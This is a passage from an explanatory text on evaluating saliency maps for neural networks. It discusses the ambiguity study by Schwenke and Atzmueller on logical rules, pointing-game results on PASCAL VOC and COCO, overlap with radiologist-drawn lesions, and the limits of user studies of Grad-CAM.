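| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The three networks give the same output whenever each cue is either fully present or absent, and the last two both compute the larger of the two inputs. Their maps differ, but each is defensible. Values of 0 and 0 are correct in the sense that losing either cue alone changes nothing. Values of 1 and 0 mark one cue that is enough for the answer, and values of 0.5 and 0.5 divide the credit equally. Checking whether a watermark could have produced the label requires a different map from checking whether removing it would change the label.

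Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this problem with short lists of logical inputs instead of images. They distinguish a minimal set of inputs, which is just enough to determine the answer, from the full set of inputs that carry relevant information. When cues are redundant, an image can have several minimal sets. For example, an "or" with two true inputs has two minimal sets, because either input alone makes the answer true. If both inputs are false, the only minimal set contains both, because the answer is false only when both are.

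They trained convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets of "and", "or" and "exclusive or" rules, each with some inputs that never affected the answer. They counted an error when a map ranked an input needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. If the needed inputs were redundant, only one of them had to rank above all the irrelevant inputs.

Among networks with perfect accuracy, the error rate averaged over the classes and all the datasets was about 26% for integrated gradients, 28% for guided Grad-CAM, 32% for DeepLIFT and 46% for Grad-CAM. None of the 14 methods was reliable under any of the rules, and "exclusive or" was generally the hardest rule. Many methods missed evidence more often when the answer depended on several inputs together, while Grad-CAM did worse with redundant inputs.

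For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller kept negative scores, set them to zero or took absolute values, whichever gave the fewest errors on this same test. This lowers the error rates, but comparing each needed input with the highest-scoring of several irrelevant ones raises them. They also acknowledge that a network with perfect accuracy can still change its output slightly when an irrelevant input changes. The study didn't include raw gradients, and its rules lack the spatial structure of photographs. It is stronger evidence that one number per input can be ambiguous than that any method will fail on images at a particular rate.

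### Regions drawn by people

Many evaluations use outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects, as the 2013 localization competition did. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the pixel with the highest score lies inside the annotated object:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

Li and colleagues ran the pointing game with VGG16 and ResNet50 on two standard photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Grad-CAM and RISE did best, with contrastive Excitation Backprop close behind on ResNet50. Raw gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and occlusion did worse. Li and colleagues attribute guided backpropagation's low score to its tendency to outline every object in the picture.

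The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each map, so Li and colleagues also measured what share of the pixels scoring above half the maximum lay on the object. RISE fell to last place on this measure because its maps also highlighted parts of the background, while Grad-CAM did well on both measures.

A faithful map can lose points for including the background, as in the earlier example of a car recognized partly by the road. Li and colleagues note that a low score could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network never learned to use the object. Uninformative maps can also score well, because the subject of a photograph is usually near the centre.

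The same limits apply when researchers compare maps with lesions that radiologists have outlined on chest X-rays. If the network relies on a hospital's timestamp, a faithful map marks the timestamp and does not overlap the lesion. A map that marked the lesion instead would score well but hide a dangerous fault. High overlap is reassuring only with separate evidence that the network uses the lesion, such as a change in its output when only the lesion is removed. Low overlap does not show whether the map or the network is at fault, and each fault needs a different repair.

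### Whether maps help people

The planted cues in these experiments could also be used to test whether people can tell from the maps what a network relies on. In the user study of Grad-CAM, people named the object that a map depicted, and in the study of adversarially trained networks, they rated the maps. Both tasks were easier than that, and neither required people to predict the network's answer for a new image or to correct a mistake.

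The Grad-CAM example of the doctor-and-nurse classifier comes closer to showing that the maps help people find faults, because they led to a correction, but it is a single case without a comparison group. A controlled study could give one group the maps and another only the images and predictions, then ask both to identify a planted watermark. Including some networks without a watermark would show how often the maps lead people to suspect a fault that isn't there.
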